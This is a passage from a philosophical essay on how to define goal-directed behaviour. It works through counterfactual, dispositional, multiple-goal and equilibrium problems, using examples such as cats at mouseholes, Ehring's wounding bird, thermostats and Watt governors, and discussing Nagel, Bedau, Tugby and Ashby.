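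Under the trivial version, every system also has every goal. A sleeping dog, for example, would have the goal of swimming the English Channel, because it would swim it unless something prevented it, and being asleep, indoors and uninterested in swimming all count as obstacles.

Woodfield's mention of the variancy may help. We know from past trials that hungry rats reach the food when only certain corridors are blocked, so we could define an obstacle as any respect in which today's conditions differ from the conditions in those trials. This doesn't require a list of obstacles, and it doesn't imply that the sleeping dog has the goal of swimming the Channel, since no change in its surroundings would get it across. But the definition now requires only that the system would reach the outcome in some other circumstances, which is so weak that even the wandering toy beetle qualifies. It also doesn't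 help with the torpedo, which might miss in any circumstances.

Even removing the obstacle may not produce the outcome. In a case that Tugby develops from Nissen's criticism, the door opens, but it is freezing outside. The dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay in the cave, though it was trying to get out a moment earlier. Adding that the dog would have left if its goal had not changed makes the definition circular, because it then uses the word "goal". Saying that the dog would have left under ideal conditions is circular too. The frost is less than ideal only because it puts the dog off leaving, so we would have to know the goal before we could say which conditions were ideal.

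### Live wires and distracted cats

Philosophers have had much the same argument about dispositions, properties such as fragility and solubility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, just as the dog can be trying to get out without ever succeeding. On a simple analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would respond in the relevant way to the relevant stimulus. For example, a wire is live if and only if a current would flow through a conductor that touched it.

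In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a machine that cuts off a wire's power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow, so by the simple analysis the wire is not live even before the conductor touches it, although it is. Martin called the machine an "electro-fink". Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition just when it would otherwise show itself.

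Tugby shows that finks cause the same trouble for goals. Suppose a cat crouching at a mousehole is trying to catch a mouse if and only if it would persistently pursue and catch a mouse that came out. Suppose also that the cat much prefers salmon, and that its owner would offer it some the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest and not catch the mouse, but it was surely hunting mice until the salmon arrived.

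Nissen had used such cases against Nagel in 1981, well before Martin's paper. One man has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Another has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would quickly pull a muscle. Neither would show the persistence that Nagel required. The second case is harder for a defender of Nagel to dismiss, because the man may be as determined as anyone. In the first case, the defender might reply that someone who gives up at the sight of a lock never had much of a goal.

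The American philosopher David Lewis proposed an amendment in 1997. He noticed that finks generally work by removing the property that underlies the disposition from the thing itself. On his analysis, a thing is disposed at time *t* to respond to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) that meets this condition: if the stimulus occurred at *t* and the thing kept the property until some later time *t′*, the stimulus and the property would together cause the response. Lewis also required them to be a complete cause as far as the thing's intrinsic properties are concerned.

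In Tugby's adaptation, the cat is trying to catch a mouse at *t* if and only if it would catch one that appeared at *t*, provided it kept certain psychological and physical properties until *t′*. The salmon is no longer a counterexample, because it takes away the cat's interest in the mouse. We can deal with the freezing dog in the same way, and with Nissen's two men if one keeps his resolve and the other his sound muscle. Tugby leaves open how to specify the properties. A reductive definition can't describe them as "wanting the mouse", but Lewis required only that there be some such property, so perhaps we don't need to name it.

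The amendment fails when something interferes from outside without changing the system. In an example Alexander Bird gave in 1998, a pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction once it exceeds a certain mass, but boron rods can prevent this by absorbing the radiation. The uranium keeps all its intrinsic properties and still doesn't react. Bird called such interference an "antidote". If the cat's owner would drop a glass bowl over any mouse that came out, the cat would stay just as hungry and alert but would not catch the mouse. We could require that nothing outside the cat interferes, but that would be another obstacle clause, and we would have to define "interfere" without mentioning what the cat is after.

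Outside interference can also make the counterfactual true when the disposition is absent. Lewis himself imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart if he heard it, so the dish would break if struck. A comparable case for goals is a toy cat on wheels in front of the mousehole, with a child nearby who would drive it by remote control after any mouse that appeared. The toy would follow the mouse around the furniture and run it down without any change in its construction. By the amended definition, the toy seems to be hunting mice even before the child picks up the control.

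### Succeeding often enough

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. This idea is promising because a fragile glass need not break every time someone drops it. Suppose there are 100 ways in which a mouse might come out of the hole. The cat would catch it in 40 of them and lose it in 55. In three the owner would bring salmon, and in two she would use the glass bowl. If 40 per cent is a suitable proportion, we can say that the cat is hunting mice without listing the salmon and the bowl as exceptions.

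But a person who buys one of a million lottery tickets has the goal of winning, even though she would win in only one case in a million. She would lose in all the others, and losing is not her goal. If we set the required proportion high enough to fit cats, we exclude her, and if we set it low enough to include her, almost any outcome that could happen by chance will count as a goal. We could set a different proportion for each kind of behaviour, but we would need a reason for each choice. If a "suitable" proportion is one high enough for the outcome to count as the goal, the definition is circular. Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter has also raised a worry about triviality against Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions.

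The proportion also depends on which cases we count. The dog nearly always gets out if we count only the cases where someone opens the cave door, but it may hardly ever get out if we count every case where it paws at the door. The choice seems to depend on whether we regard the shut door as part of the dog's situation or as an obstacle, which is the question we hoped to avoid by using proportions.

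Even if we found a counterfactual that fitted every case, we could still ask what makes it true. Tugby offers two options: either the dog's goal determines what it would do, or what it would do determines its goal. A reductive definition requires the second, but it seems more natural to say that the dog would go through the door because it wants to get out. Tugby takes this as a reason to treat goal-directedness as an irreducible power. I think the argument is weaker for machines, because a torpedo's wiring is enough to explain why it would turn if the ship turned.

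### Goals that nothing could reach

The lottery player could win, but the philosopher Douglas Ehring also considered goals that are impossible to reach, including in *Teleology and impossible goals* (1986). Tugby describes an example that Ehring used against Nagel in 1984, in which a man called Smith has the goal of accelerating a spaceship beyond the speed of light. According to relativity, getting a ship to 99 per cent of that speed takes nearly five times as much energy as getting it to 90 per cent, and 99.9 per cent takes more than 16 times as much. No finite amount of energy would get it to the speed of light. Smith would therefore fail in every case that the laws of nature allow, however few obstacles he met.

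We might instead ask what would happen if the laws of physics were different. Under Newton's laws, a ship that kept accelerating would eventually pass the speed of light. But under some other laws, the ship's engine wouldn't work or Smith wouldn't exist. If we choose Newton's laws because they would let Smith succeed, we already have his goal in mind.

Another possibility is that a system can be directed at an outcome if it can keep getting closer to that outcome. Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, argues that it can be rational to pursue an impossible goal if one can approach it without a known limit. This claim is about which goals are rational, not what it is to have a goal, but it suggests a definition. The definition wouldn't fit Smith very well. If he wants to travel at twice the speed of light, his ship can get arbitrarily close to the speed of light but never reach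 it, and that is only half the speed he wants.

Squaring the circle fits this definition better. The task is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square must have sides of length √π, or about 1.77245. But these tools can produce only lengths we can get from 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, which implies that √π is not one of these lengths. We can still construct lengths as close to √π as we like, such as √(22/7), which is about 1.77281, and √(355/113), which agrees with √π to six decimal places.

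Yet being able to get closer doesn't show that someone is trying to square the circle. A draughtsman who only wants a good approximation might draw the same lines. He would stop at √(355/113), whereas a circle-squarer who knew it was not exact would carry on.

It is hard to see how any counterfactual could cover her case. With more time or a better compass, she would still fail. We could ask what she would do if the circle could be squared, but squaring it is logically impossible. On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Lewis helped to develop, any statement about what would follow from an impossibility is automatically true. It would then be true that she would square the circle, but also that the sleeping dog would. Some philosophers reject this part of the account, but they would need to explain how we could find out what happens in impossible situations.

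Drawing on Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology*, Tugby suggests that one might treat intentional action separately. The circle-squarer has an impossible goal because she has a misguided intention, and an intention can be about something that could never happen. Braithwaite could readily accept this, since he had already set intentional action aside. Nagel would find it harder to accept because he wanted a single definition for people, organisms and machines. Tugby counts the loss of a unified account as a disadvantage.

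Machines may have impossible goals too. Imagine a freezer whose motor runs whenever its sensor registers a temperature above the setting on its dial. If someone sets the dial to −300 °C, the motor will run until it breaks down, because nothing can be colder than about −273 °C. A second freezer of the same kind, set to −400 °C, would do exactly the same in every physically possible situation, so any difference between the two freezers' goals can't lie in what they would do at those settings. It seems reasonable to say that both freezers aim to get as cold as possible, but the same reasoning would give the circle-squarer the same goal as the draughtsman, who was happy with an approximation.

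## If behaviour fits several goals, which one is its goal?

If behaviour has a goal only when it reaches that goal, its actual outcome limits which goals it could have had. A cat that has just caught a mouse has not caught a bird, so catching a bird was not its goal. But to cover the dog in the cave, a definition has to allow for behaviour that fails to reach its goal, and then the actual outcome no longer limits the candidates. We have to choose among all the outcomes that the behaviour might have led to. Tugby reports that Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

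Scheffler's example is again the cat at the empty mousehole, which would chase a mouse that came out, whichever way it ran. But suppose someone put down a bowl of cream instead. The cat would go to the cream, whether the bowl was by the door or under the table, and would walk round a chair to reach it. There is therefore also a range of hypothetical field conditions each of which, in Scheffler's words, "determines a cream-attaining causal chain". Yet the cat is not waiting for cream. One can set out the argument as follows:

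1. Behaviour is directed at an outcome if it would lead to that outcome under a range of possible conditions, whether or not those conditions ever hold.
2. The cat's crouching would lead to a mouse under one such range of conditions, and to cream under another.
3. The crouching is therefore directed at getting cream as well as at catching a mouse.

The conclusion is false and the second claim is stipulated in the example, so the first claim must be wrong. This is the multiple-goal counterexample. The philosopher's stone and the trapped dog showed that some definitions are too narrow, while the cream shows that the repaired definition is too broad. It correctly counts the mouse as a goal, but it also counts the cream and, by the same reasoning, birds, salmon and pieces of string.

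### Cream, sawdust and small dark things

The cream is an alternative goal, which the cat would pursue if it had the chance but is not pursuing now. This problem is easy to confuse with two others that don't depend on failure.

One counterexample concerns by-products and intermediate steps. Suppose there is sawdust on the floor behind the door in Braithwaite's maze. Whenever the hungry rat reaches the food, it has also gone through the doorway and got sawdust on its paws. If the experimenter blocks the door, none of these happens. The three outcomes have the same variancy, so the rat's behaviour is equally plastic with respect to each. But going through the doorway is only a step on the way to the food, and the sawdust on its paws is a by-product that doesn't benefit the rat. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives a similar example in which a heart makes throbbing sounds whenever it pumps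 blood, although making sounds is not its function.

The other problem is that a single outcome can be described more broadly or more narrowly. A cat that catches a mouse has also caught a rodent, an animal and a meal. These are all descriptions of the same capture, whereas the sawdust is a further effect of running to the food. A frog that catches a fly has also caught a small dark moving thing. In a pond where flies are the only small dark moving things, the frog succeeds under one description exactly when it succeeds under the other.

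If a definition required the animal to get its goal, it would rule out cream as the goal whenever the cat got a mouse and no cream. It would not rule out the sawdust or the small dark thing, because the animal gets those every time it reaches its goal.

### More observation

We could try to find the goal by disturbing the system, as Tugby suggests. This works best if we interfere with one outcome and leave the others alone. If we sweep up the sawdust, the rat still runs to the food and doesn't look for sawdust. If we put the food in front of the door, a hungry rat stops and eats it without going through. If we take away only the food, the rat searches the far end of the maze, and after enough such trials it may stop going there.

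These trials separate the goal from its by-products and from steps that matter only as a means to it. The rat compensates when the food moves, but not when the sawdust is lost. The same method works for the heart, which speeds up when blood pressure falls but would not beat more loudly if a doctor could muffle its sounds without affecting the flow of blood.

The method is less helpful when one description of the goal is broader than the other. An experimenter can't let a cat catch a mouse without also letting it catch a rodent. She can offer it a vole, which it will probably chase too, but this might show either that the cat was after rodents all along or only that voles are an alternative goal, like cream.

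In the cream case, more observation makes the problem worse, because each new thing the cat turns out to pursue becomes another goal of its crouching. The trials show what the cat would go after if someone offered it, not what it is waiting for.

### What the crouching varies with

A natural objection to Scheffler's example is that the crouching contributes nothing to getting the cream. The cat could have reached the bowl just as easily from the sofa. This suggests we should choose as the goal the outcome that best explains the variation in what the cat is already doing, such as its crouching in one place and not another.

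Suppose a kitchen has two mouseholes, and only one smells of mice at a time. The owner always serves cream in the same bowl, which she or he keeps either by the sink or by the door.

| Smell of mice | Cream bowl | Where the cat crouches |
|---|---|---|
| Left hole | By the sink | Left hole |
| Left hole | By the door | Left hole |
| Right hole | By the sink | Right hole |
| Right hole | By the door | Right hole |

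The cat moves when the smell moves but not when the bowl does. Its movements also make it more likely to catch a mouse, since watching the left hole is of little use if the mouse is behind the right one. A cat waiting for cream would probably have followed the bowl, so we can exclude cream as the goal, even though this cat would drink it at once if it came.

Sommerhoff's directive correlation contains most of this idea, but it also requires the actual response to succeed, which can't happen at an empty hole. We would have to drop that requirement and keep the others.

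The word "explains" can also make the definition circular. If we mean that the cat crouches by the left hole because this will get it a mouse, we have assumed the kind of explanation that the definition was supposed to account for. It is safer to say only that the cat's position varies in a way that makes the outcome more likely. But this is also true of by-products, since crouching by the correct hole makes it more likely that a mouse will squeak and that the other mice will take fright. We then need both methods, one to exclude the cream and the other to exclude the squeak. Neither method can settle whether the cat is after a mouse or a rodent, because moving to the correct hole improves its chances of getting both.

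### The bird that only wounds

A harder case is Ehring's 1984 example, quoted by Tugby, of a bird of prey that "systematically misses its target, generally only wounding rather than killing". We can imagine that the bird follows its prey around bushes, corrects for the wind, and almost always ends by wounding the animal. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to wounding, and the changes in its flight make a wound more likely. An observer would naturally conclude that its goal is to wound, although in Ehring's example its goal is to kill. The definition therefore gives the wrong goal for the bird, whereas for the cat it gave the right goal and an extra one.

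In one version of Tugby's example, the prey cast unusual shadows that disorientate the bird. More observation would resolve this case, because the bird would kill its prey in better light. In the other version, the bird's behaviour leads to a wound whenever it meets prey, so observing it in different surroundings wouldn't resolve the case.

Bedau makes a similar objection about defective systems in general. He says they would count as directed to the wrong goal, because they are plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads two degrees too high. The thermostat will keep the room at 18, however often people open the windows. The definition implies that its goal is 18 degrees and that it is working perfectly.

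Perhaps 20 degrees is the goal of the thermostat's owner but not of the thermostat. To identify the bird's goal, we could look at what happens after the strike. Russell observed that an organism usually stays active if it has not reached its goal, so if the bird strikes again whenever a wounded animal is still within reach, it is probably trying to kill. But suppose the first strike always exhausts the bird, so it never attempts a second. Then a bird that aimed to kill might behave the same in every situation as one that aimed only to wound.

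A defender might reply that such a bird does not aim to kill, and that the example only assumes that it does. Killing might be the function of the bird's strikes and wounding their goal, just as the goal of the plankton's movement is constant light though its function is something else. But then the bird would succeed every time its prey escaped with an injury, and most people would say that it had failed.

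### What past learning has reinforced

Scheffler himself appealed to learning. An outcome reinforces a behaviour if it makes the animal more likely to repeat that behaviour. The cat has caught mice by crouching at holes, and those catches reinforced the crouching. It has also had cream, but by sitting next to its bowl. On this view, the crouching is directed at catching a mouse because mice reinforced it and cream did not. The reinforcement happened in the past, so the crouching can be directed at catching a mouse even if the hole is empty today.

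The appeal to learning deals very well with alternative goals. The cat may prefer cream to mice, and may abandon the hole as soon as it sees a bowl of cream, but that has no bearing on how it came to crouch there. It also gives a sensible answer about cats trained differently. If someone had trained a second cat to crouch at mouseholes by bringing it cream each time, that cat's crouching would be directed at getting cream, even if the two cats looked alike as they waited.

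Learning can also exclude by-products. Squeaks followed the first cat's crouching as regularly as meals did, but squeaks without meals would probably not have kept it coming back. Intermediate steps are less clear, because something that regularly comes just before food can itself become reinforcing. A rat may learn to press a lever for a click that it has often heard before meals. The click then counts as a goal of the rat's pressing, which may be the right result.

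The goal of Ehring's bird depends on the bird's past. If it killed plenty of prey before an injury spoiled its aim, those kills may have reinforced the way it hunts, and we can say that its goal is still to kill. If it has only ever wounded its prey, no kills have reinforced the way it hunts.

The main drawback is that many goal-directed things have no suitable history of learning. A kitten may crouch at a mousehole before it has caught anything. Tadpoles do not learn to become frogs, and an ordinary thermostat does not learn at all. No alchemist ever found the philosopher's stone, so finding it cannot have reinforced the search. Wright later offered a broader account based on causal history, which does not depend on learning. Nagel could not accept either account as a definition, because he held that a system's goal depends on its present organisation.

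Nor can past learning decide between broader and narrower descriptions. Every mouse that reinforced the cat's crouching was also a rodent and a meal.

### Accepting several goals

So far we have assumed that the behaviour has just one goal, but Garson says that any system may have several, and that we can analyse a sufficiently complex system as a hierarchy of goal-directed systems. The philosopher Christopher Boorse put an organism's survival and reproduction at the top and called them its "apical goals". Getting through the doorway can then be a goal in its own right for the rat, while also serving the goal of eating, which serves survival. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also treat goals as nested means and ends, but they call the arrangement a "heterarchy", an ordering that need not have a single top.

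Allowing behaviour to have several goals at once is the best way to deal with intermediate steps, since we don't have to choose between the doorway and the food. It also makes some broader descriptions harmless, because we can say that the cat is after both a mouse and a meal. But it gives us no reason to count the sawdust as a goal, because the sawdust is not a means to anything the rat pursues.

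The cream example requires us to distinguish the goals of a system from the goals of its behaviour. Nagel, who attributed goals to systems, could say that the cat is directed towards both mice and cream. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that the cat is crouching at the hole in order to get cream, so a list of everything the cat would pursue isn't enough to explain the crouching.

According to Garson, several critics argued that accounts of this kind cannot determine a system's goal, so someone has to stipulate it arbitrarily. He replies that nobody needs to stipulate that the body keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water, because this follows from the definition of a goal and some elementary physiology. He is right that a physiologist can't just decide that the goal is 80 per cent, because the body does not restore that level. But blood that is 90 per cent water is also 10 per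 cent other things, and the body restores that proportion just as reliably. Physiology gives no grounds for calling one of these the goal rather than the other, though the choice hardly matters in this case because they are the same state.

### Is there always a fact about the goal?

Sometimes we don't know what a system's goal is because we lack evidence, and sometimes there may be no fact about what its goal is. Tugby supposes that his baby son has sometimes cried at night while his parents slept through it. The goal of the crying could have been to get milk, to play or to be cuddled. Intuitively, there should be a definite answer. Tugby argues that anyone who bases goals on behaviour alone faces more than a lack of evidence here, since it is hard to see what in the behaviour could settle which goal it was.

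The answer depends partly on what the baby would have done. Suppose milk would have quietened him, but a toy or a cuddle would not. His parents slept through the crying, so nobody found this out, but that is only a lack of evidence, at least if the definition can use counterfactuals. Now suppose that milk, a toy and a cuddle would all have worked equally well, and that he would have cried in the same way whichever was available. Then a definition based on behaviour can't pick out one of the three, however much evidence we collect. This may even be correct, since a baby can be unhappy without being unhappy about anything so specific.

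It is harder to accept that there is no fact about which goal an animal has when the answer determines whether it has made a mistake. A frog will also snap at a small dark pellet thrown past it. Like the robot that stopped at a photograph of a key, the frog has made a mistake under one description of its goal and succeeded under another. An experimenter could know about every snap the frog has made or would make and still not know which description is right, because both fit all the snaps. Unless the frog's history or inner workings determine which is right, there is no fact about which goal it has.

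## Why is a marble in a bowl not goal-directed?

Nobody doubts that the frog has some goal when it snaps at the pellet, even if there is no fact about which goal it has. But hardly anyone thinks a marble in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom, though that is the obvious candidate for its goal and the marble gets there almost every time. Definitions that are too narrow to cover the trapped dog are therefore also too broad, because they include things that seem to have no goal at all.

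Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. A system is in equilibrium when it has settled into a steady state, as when a marble lies still at the bottom of a bowl. Similarly, friction and air resistance slow a damped pendulum until its bob hangs motionless below the pivot. Both systems are plastic because they reach the same state from many starting positions, and persistent because they return to it after someone pushes them.

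Nagel's definition in terms of parts and variations doesn't obviously exclude a pendulum. Let *G* be the state in which the bob hangs still at its lowest point, and suppose a gust of wind blows it to the left. The bob would not come back if the sideways force on it stayed at zero, but the force changes as the bob moves and now pulls it to the right. The bob swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it is in *G* again. The same happens after a wide range of gusts.

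### Independent variables

Such cases are the main reason Nagel required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, the value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Sommerhoff had used a similar requirement, which excludes the seesaw.

A simple pendulum seems to fail this test because the bob's position fixes the force that pulls it back. Gravity pulls a 1-kilogram bob back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons when it is 10 degrees from the vertical, and about 3.4 newtons at 20 degrees. The bob can't be at 20 degrees while the force is only 1.7 newtons. An animal's heat loss doesn't fix its heat production in this way, since an animal could lose 8 units of heat and make only 5, as the one with stuck muscles did.

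It is hard to say which variables must be independent, and Bedau considers five answers. The table shows his verdicts on the first four when applied to several kinds of pendulum and to the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in a mammal's blood. A successful condition would include the kidneys and muscles and exclude every pendulum.

| What the condition requires | Simple pendulum | Rubber and balloon pendulums | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles |
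|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Independent restoring forces that work in coordination | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Deflecting variables independent of restoring ones | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature of the air. The balloon pendulum hangs from a balloon that drifts up and down, so gravity on the bob varies slightly. Each has a second variable that nobody could work out from the strength of gravity alone, so each meets the first condition. But these variations do not give either pendulum a goal. Bedau adds that most real pendulums meet the condition too, because their length, mass or air resistance varies a little.

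He grants too much in saying that the first condition excludes even a simple pendulum. The bob's position and speed at any moment are independent, since it can pass through the same point slowly or fast. If we count these as two variables, the condition excludes hardly anything.

A defender of Nagel could reply that only gravity brings the bob back, not temperature or altitude, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the water in the blood. The second condition therefore requires two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the centre, but the pendulum still has no goal.

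The position of the bob fixes both pulls, so they may not count as independent. But the concentration of water in the blood likewise fixes what the kidneys and the muscles do, so both systems fail if "independent" is read strictly and pass if it is read loosely. The second condition is also too narrow. A Watt governor restores an engine's speed only by changing the flow of steam, so it has one restoring variable, yet Nagel regarded an engine with a governor as clearly goal-directed.

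Perhaps the magnetic pendulum is not goal-directed because gravity and magnetism do not work together. The third condition therefore requires coordination, but Bedau points out that this also excludes the kidneys and muscles. In Nagel's simplified account, each responds directly only to the water in the blood, not to the other. In real mammals, the brain does coordinate thirst with a hormone that acts on the kidneys, but the condition is too strict even so. A body whose organs each responded separately to the blood could still keep its water constant, and we would have as much reason to call that its goal.

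### Disturbance and response

The fourth condition, which is closer to what Nagel said about pendulums, requires the variables that push the system away from *G* to be independent of those that bring it back. Bedau says that every pendulum in the table fails this condition because the disturbing and restoring forces are equal and opposite at each moment. That is true when a steady wind holds the bob to one side, but if the forces always balanced, a displaced bob would never start to move back. Bedau could reach the same conclusion from the weaker claim that the bob's displacement determines the restoring force.

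But the fourth condition excludes too much, a criticism Bedau attributes to Woodfield (1976). A system regulates something well by matching its response to the disturbance. As long as the cold animal's muscles work, its heat loss determines its heat production, just as the bob's position determines the force on it. The animal whose muscles are stuck at 5 can't keep itself warm, yet it comes closer to meeting the condition because its heat production doesn't depend on its heat loss.

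Nagel could have stressed the words "at the same moment". If the muscles take a minute to respond, the animal's heat production depends on how much heat it was losing a minute ago, and any level of production is compatible with any level of loss now. But then the animal would have a goal only because it responds slowly. An animal that responded instantly would have no goal, even though it would keep warm better.

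### Uncoupling a governor and breaking a bowl

Nagel instead replied to Woodfield by asking where the match between disturbance and response comes from. The fifth condition requires the disturbance and response to be independent, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau's wording of the condition also mentions the variables' role in "goal-directed processes", a phrase that a reductive definition would have to leave out.

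Nagel's example was the Watt governor. While the governor is connected to the engine, the engine's speed determines how far the governor's arms spread. If someone uncouples it, any speed is compatible with any spread, because no known law of nature connects the two. The connection depends on how the machine is built. Nagel added that if a law of nature did connect them, we could no longer call the system goal-directed.

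The word "known" is a weakness in this reply. Suppes explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the known laws, and saw this as an honest admission about the state of science. But then a discovery in physics could mean that a system no longer has a goal, even though nothing in the system has changed. It would be better to say that no law, known or unknown, connects the variables. We might then sometimes be mistaken about which systems have goals, but that is a much smaller problem.

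Bedau's main objection is that the fifth condition still admits the marble. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing brings the marble back when it moves. The balance between disturbance and response therefore depends on the bowl's structure, just as the governor's depends on its connections. He concludes that the marble and bowl are goal-directed by Nagel's test.

The comparison between the marble and the governor is fair up to a point. The marble rolls back because the bowl slopes up on every side, and no law of nature requires that shape. If we turn the bowl upside down and balance the marble on top, a slight push will make it roll off and not return. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby similarly observes that connecting one part of the governor the wrong way round will probably make the system unstable, since a rise in speed will let in more steam. He also stresses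 that stability belongs to a whole system and not to any of its parts, which is as true of the marble and bowl as of the engine and governor.

But breaking the bowl doesn't have quite the same effect as uncoupling the governor. An engineer can set the uncoupled engine's speed and the spread of the arms separately. After someone slices off the sides of the bowl, the marble can lie anywhere on the remaining flat piece, but the sideways pull of gravity is zero wherever it lies. Because the pull can take only one value, the variables do not become independent in Nagel's sense. Bedau shows that the marble's return depends on structure, but he needs to show that breaking the structure makes the variables independent.

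A door with a spring is a better example for Bedau's point. When the wind blows the door open, the spring stretches and pulls it shut. While the spring is attached, the angle of the door fixes the spring's length. If we unhook the spring, the door can stand at any angle while someone stretches the spring to any length. No law of nature connects the angle to the length, so the door meets Nagel's condition in the same way as the governor. Yet the door seems no more goal-directed than the marble. Anyone who feels that the door aims to close may be thinking of the person who fitted the spring, but a springy creeper that had grown across the doorway would pull it shut just as well. So Bedau is right about the fifth condition, even though his example doesn't establish it.

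### Energy, feedback and complexity

The spring and the governor still differ in their source of energy. The spring gives back only the energy that the wind put into it, and the marble rolls down with energy it gained when someone pushed it up the side, but the engine draws on its own boiler. The 1943 paper's energy condition therefore excludes both the marble and the door. However, it also excludes the soaring bird and allows Perry's candle flame, which burns its own wax and recovers its shape after a gust.

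Tugby suggests adding a requirement of negative feedback instead. He thinks pendulums and balls in bowls are clearly not negative feedback mechanisms, and he treats the requirement as describing one kind of mechanism that would satisfy Nagel's condition. But the requirement is hard to state in a way that excludes the marble. Suppose the bowl is full of honey. Near the bottom, the marble's speed is roughly proportional to its distance from the lowest point, so in each equal period it covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is one half, the marble's distances form the same series as the errors of the device on the track that halved its error at each step.

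*Design for a Brain* gives a test for feedback that doesn't depend on such a series. The experimenter holds all but two variables constant and checks whether changing one of the two affects the other. In a steam engine with a governor, if the flow of steam is held constant, changing the engine's speed moves the governor's arms, but moving the arms doesn't change the speed. By testing each pair, the experimenter finds a circuit in which speed affects the arms, the arms affect the steam, and the steam affects the speed. But a pendulum also has a circuit, because the bob's position affects how its speed changes and its speed affects how its position changes.

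Tugby also says that feedback systems contain something like a detector. The governor's arms seem to act as one, because their spread depends on the engine's speed and controls the steam. But the door's spring is much the same, because its length depends on the door's angle and controls how hard it pulls.

We could combine the two ideas and require a detector that controls energy from a separate source. This is probably the best of the repairs, since it includes governors, thermostats and torpedoes and excludes both the marble and the door. The sun is a harder case because it supplies its own energy and corrects changes in its output, yet few people would say that it aims to shine steadily. If fusion in its core speeds up, the core heats up and expands, which cools it and slows the fusion. We could insist that the detector and the energy source be separate parts, which they aren't in the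 sun, but it is hard to see why that should matter so much to having a goal.

Bedau considers one further condition, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. It requires that the causal connection between the disturbance and the response not be "simple and direct". To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon over an electromagnet. He then hangs it from a second pendulum, puts everything in a chamber without gravity, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the chamber's temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

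This pendulum has no goal, but many of the additions affect only the background. The traffic changes the length of the rubber band whether or not anything has moved the bob, and the magnet still pulls the bob back directly when something moves it. A defender of the condition could say that this connection is as simple as before, but she would still have to explain how complicated a connection must be and why the short one in a simple thermostat is complicated enough. Bedau concludes that no such condition will work, and that the marble isn't goal-directed because its behavior doesn't benefit anyone or anything.

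### Accepting the marble

One could also let the marble count as goal-directed. Ashby pointed out that a pendulum displaced to either side develops a force in the opposite direction. He used this to refute the idea that matching a response to a disturbance is a sign of intelligence or life. He wrote that a medieval scientist would have said "the pendulum seeks the centre", recognising that one may describe the behaviour of a stable system as "goal-seeking".

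He described the thermostat in the same terms. When someone changes the setting, the temperature follows it as if the setting were a goal. The same is true of a pendulum, although it has no dial. If we move the peg it hangs from, the bob's resting place moves and the bob follows. Tugby suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would also have accepted simple cases, since in 1950 they seemed willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

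Ashby had a good reason to use the word "goal-seeking" so broadly. He wanted to show that machines can correct their errors, and that goal-seeking can become as complex as we like without any "vital" factor. One of his examples was an automatic gun that used radar echoes from both an aircraft and its own bursting shells to bring the next burst closer to the aircraft. Counting a pendulum as the simplest case of goal-seeking does not weaken this argument.

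It may be easier to accept that the marble is goal-directed if goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Braithwaite and Nagel believed. Tugby suggests that a ball in a bowl could be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile, because it returns to the bottom only from a narrow range of positions within the bowl. But a wide range does not always indicate a goal. A pendulum on a stiff rod returns to its lowest point from every position except perfectly upright. Falcons do pursue a goal, and they often miss. The variety of disturbances a system can overcome may be a better guide. A low ridge will stop the marble halfway down, whereas the rat finds another corridor when one is blocked. Later writers have tried to measure such differences.

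Another option is to count some of these systems as goal-directed, but only if someone takes an interest in the state they reach. Ducasse had said something similar about the water level in a tank. Bedau replies that no system would then have been goal-directed before people existed, and that undiscovered forms of life would have no goals now. Someone might also care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but this wouldn't make the marble and bowl goal-directed.

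Nagel excluded equilibrium systems because the concept of goal-directedness would otherwise apply to "well nigh all processes". It "would not be differentiating", he wrote, and so would be superfluous. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* quotes Ashby's even stronger claim that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one go towards states of equilibrium. If he was right, counting movement towards equilibrium as goal-directed would make every such system goal-directed.

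But it is an overstatement, because some chaotic systems that lose no energy wander among their possible states without ever settling. A simpler exception is a pendulum without friction. Bedau counts its steady swing as an equilibrium, but an extra push at the bottom of the swing would make it permanently wider. A marble on a level table stays wherever friction stops it, and a marble on top of a dome rolls away. So Ashby's broad concept does distinguish some systems from others, and Nagel's worry is not quite right as he stated it.

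Ashby's usage of goal-seeking distinguishes stable systems from the rest, and we already have the word "stable" for that. It counts a stone rolling to the bottom of a valley as seeking a goal, just as much as a cat chasing a mouse. But the cat can go around a fence in its way and the stone can't, so we would still need another word for this ability.

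## Do accounts based on mind, history or value do better?

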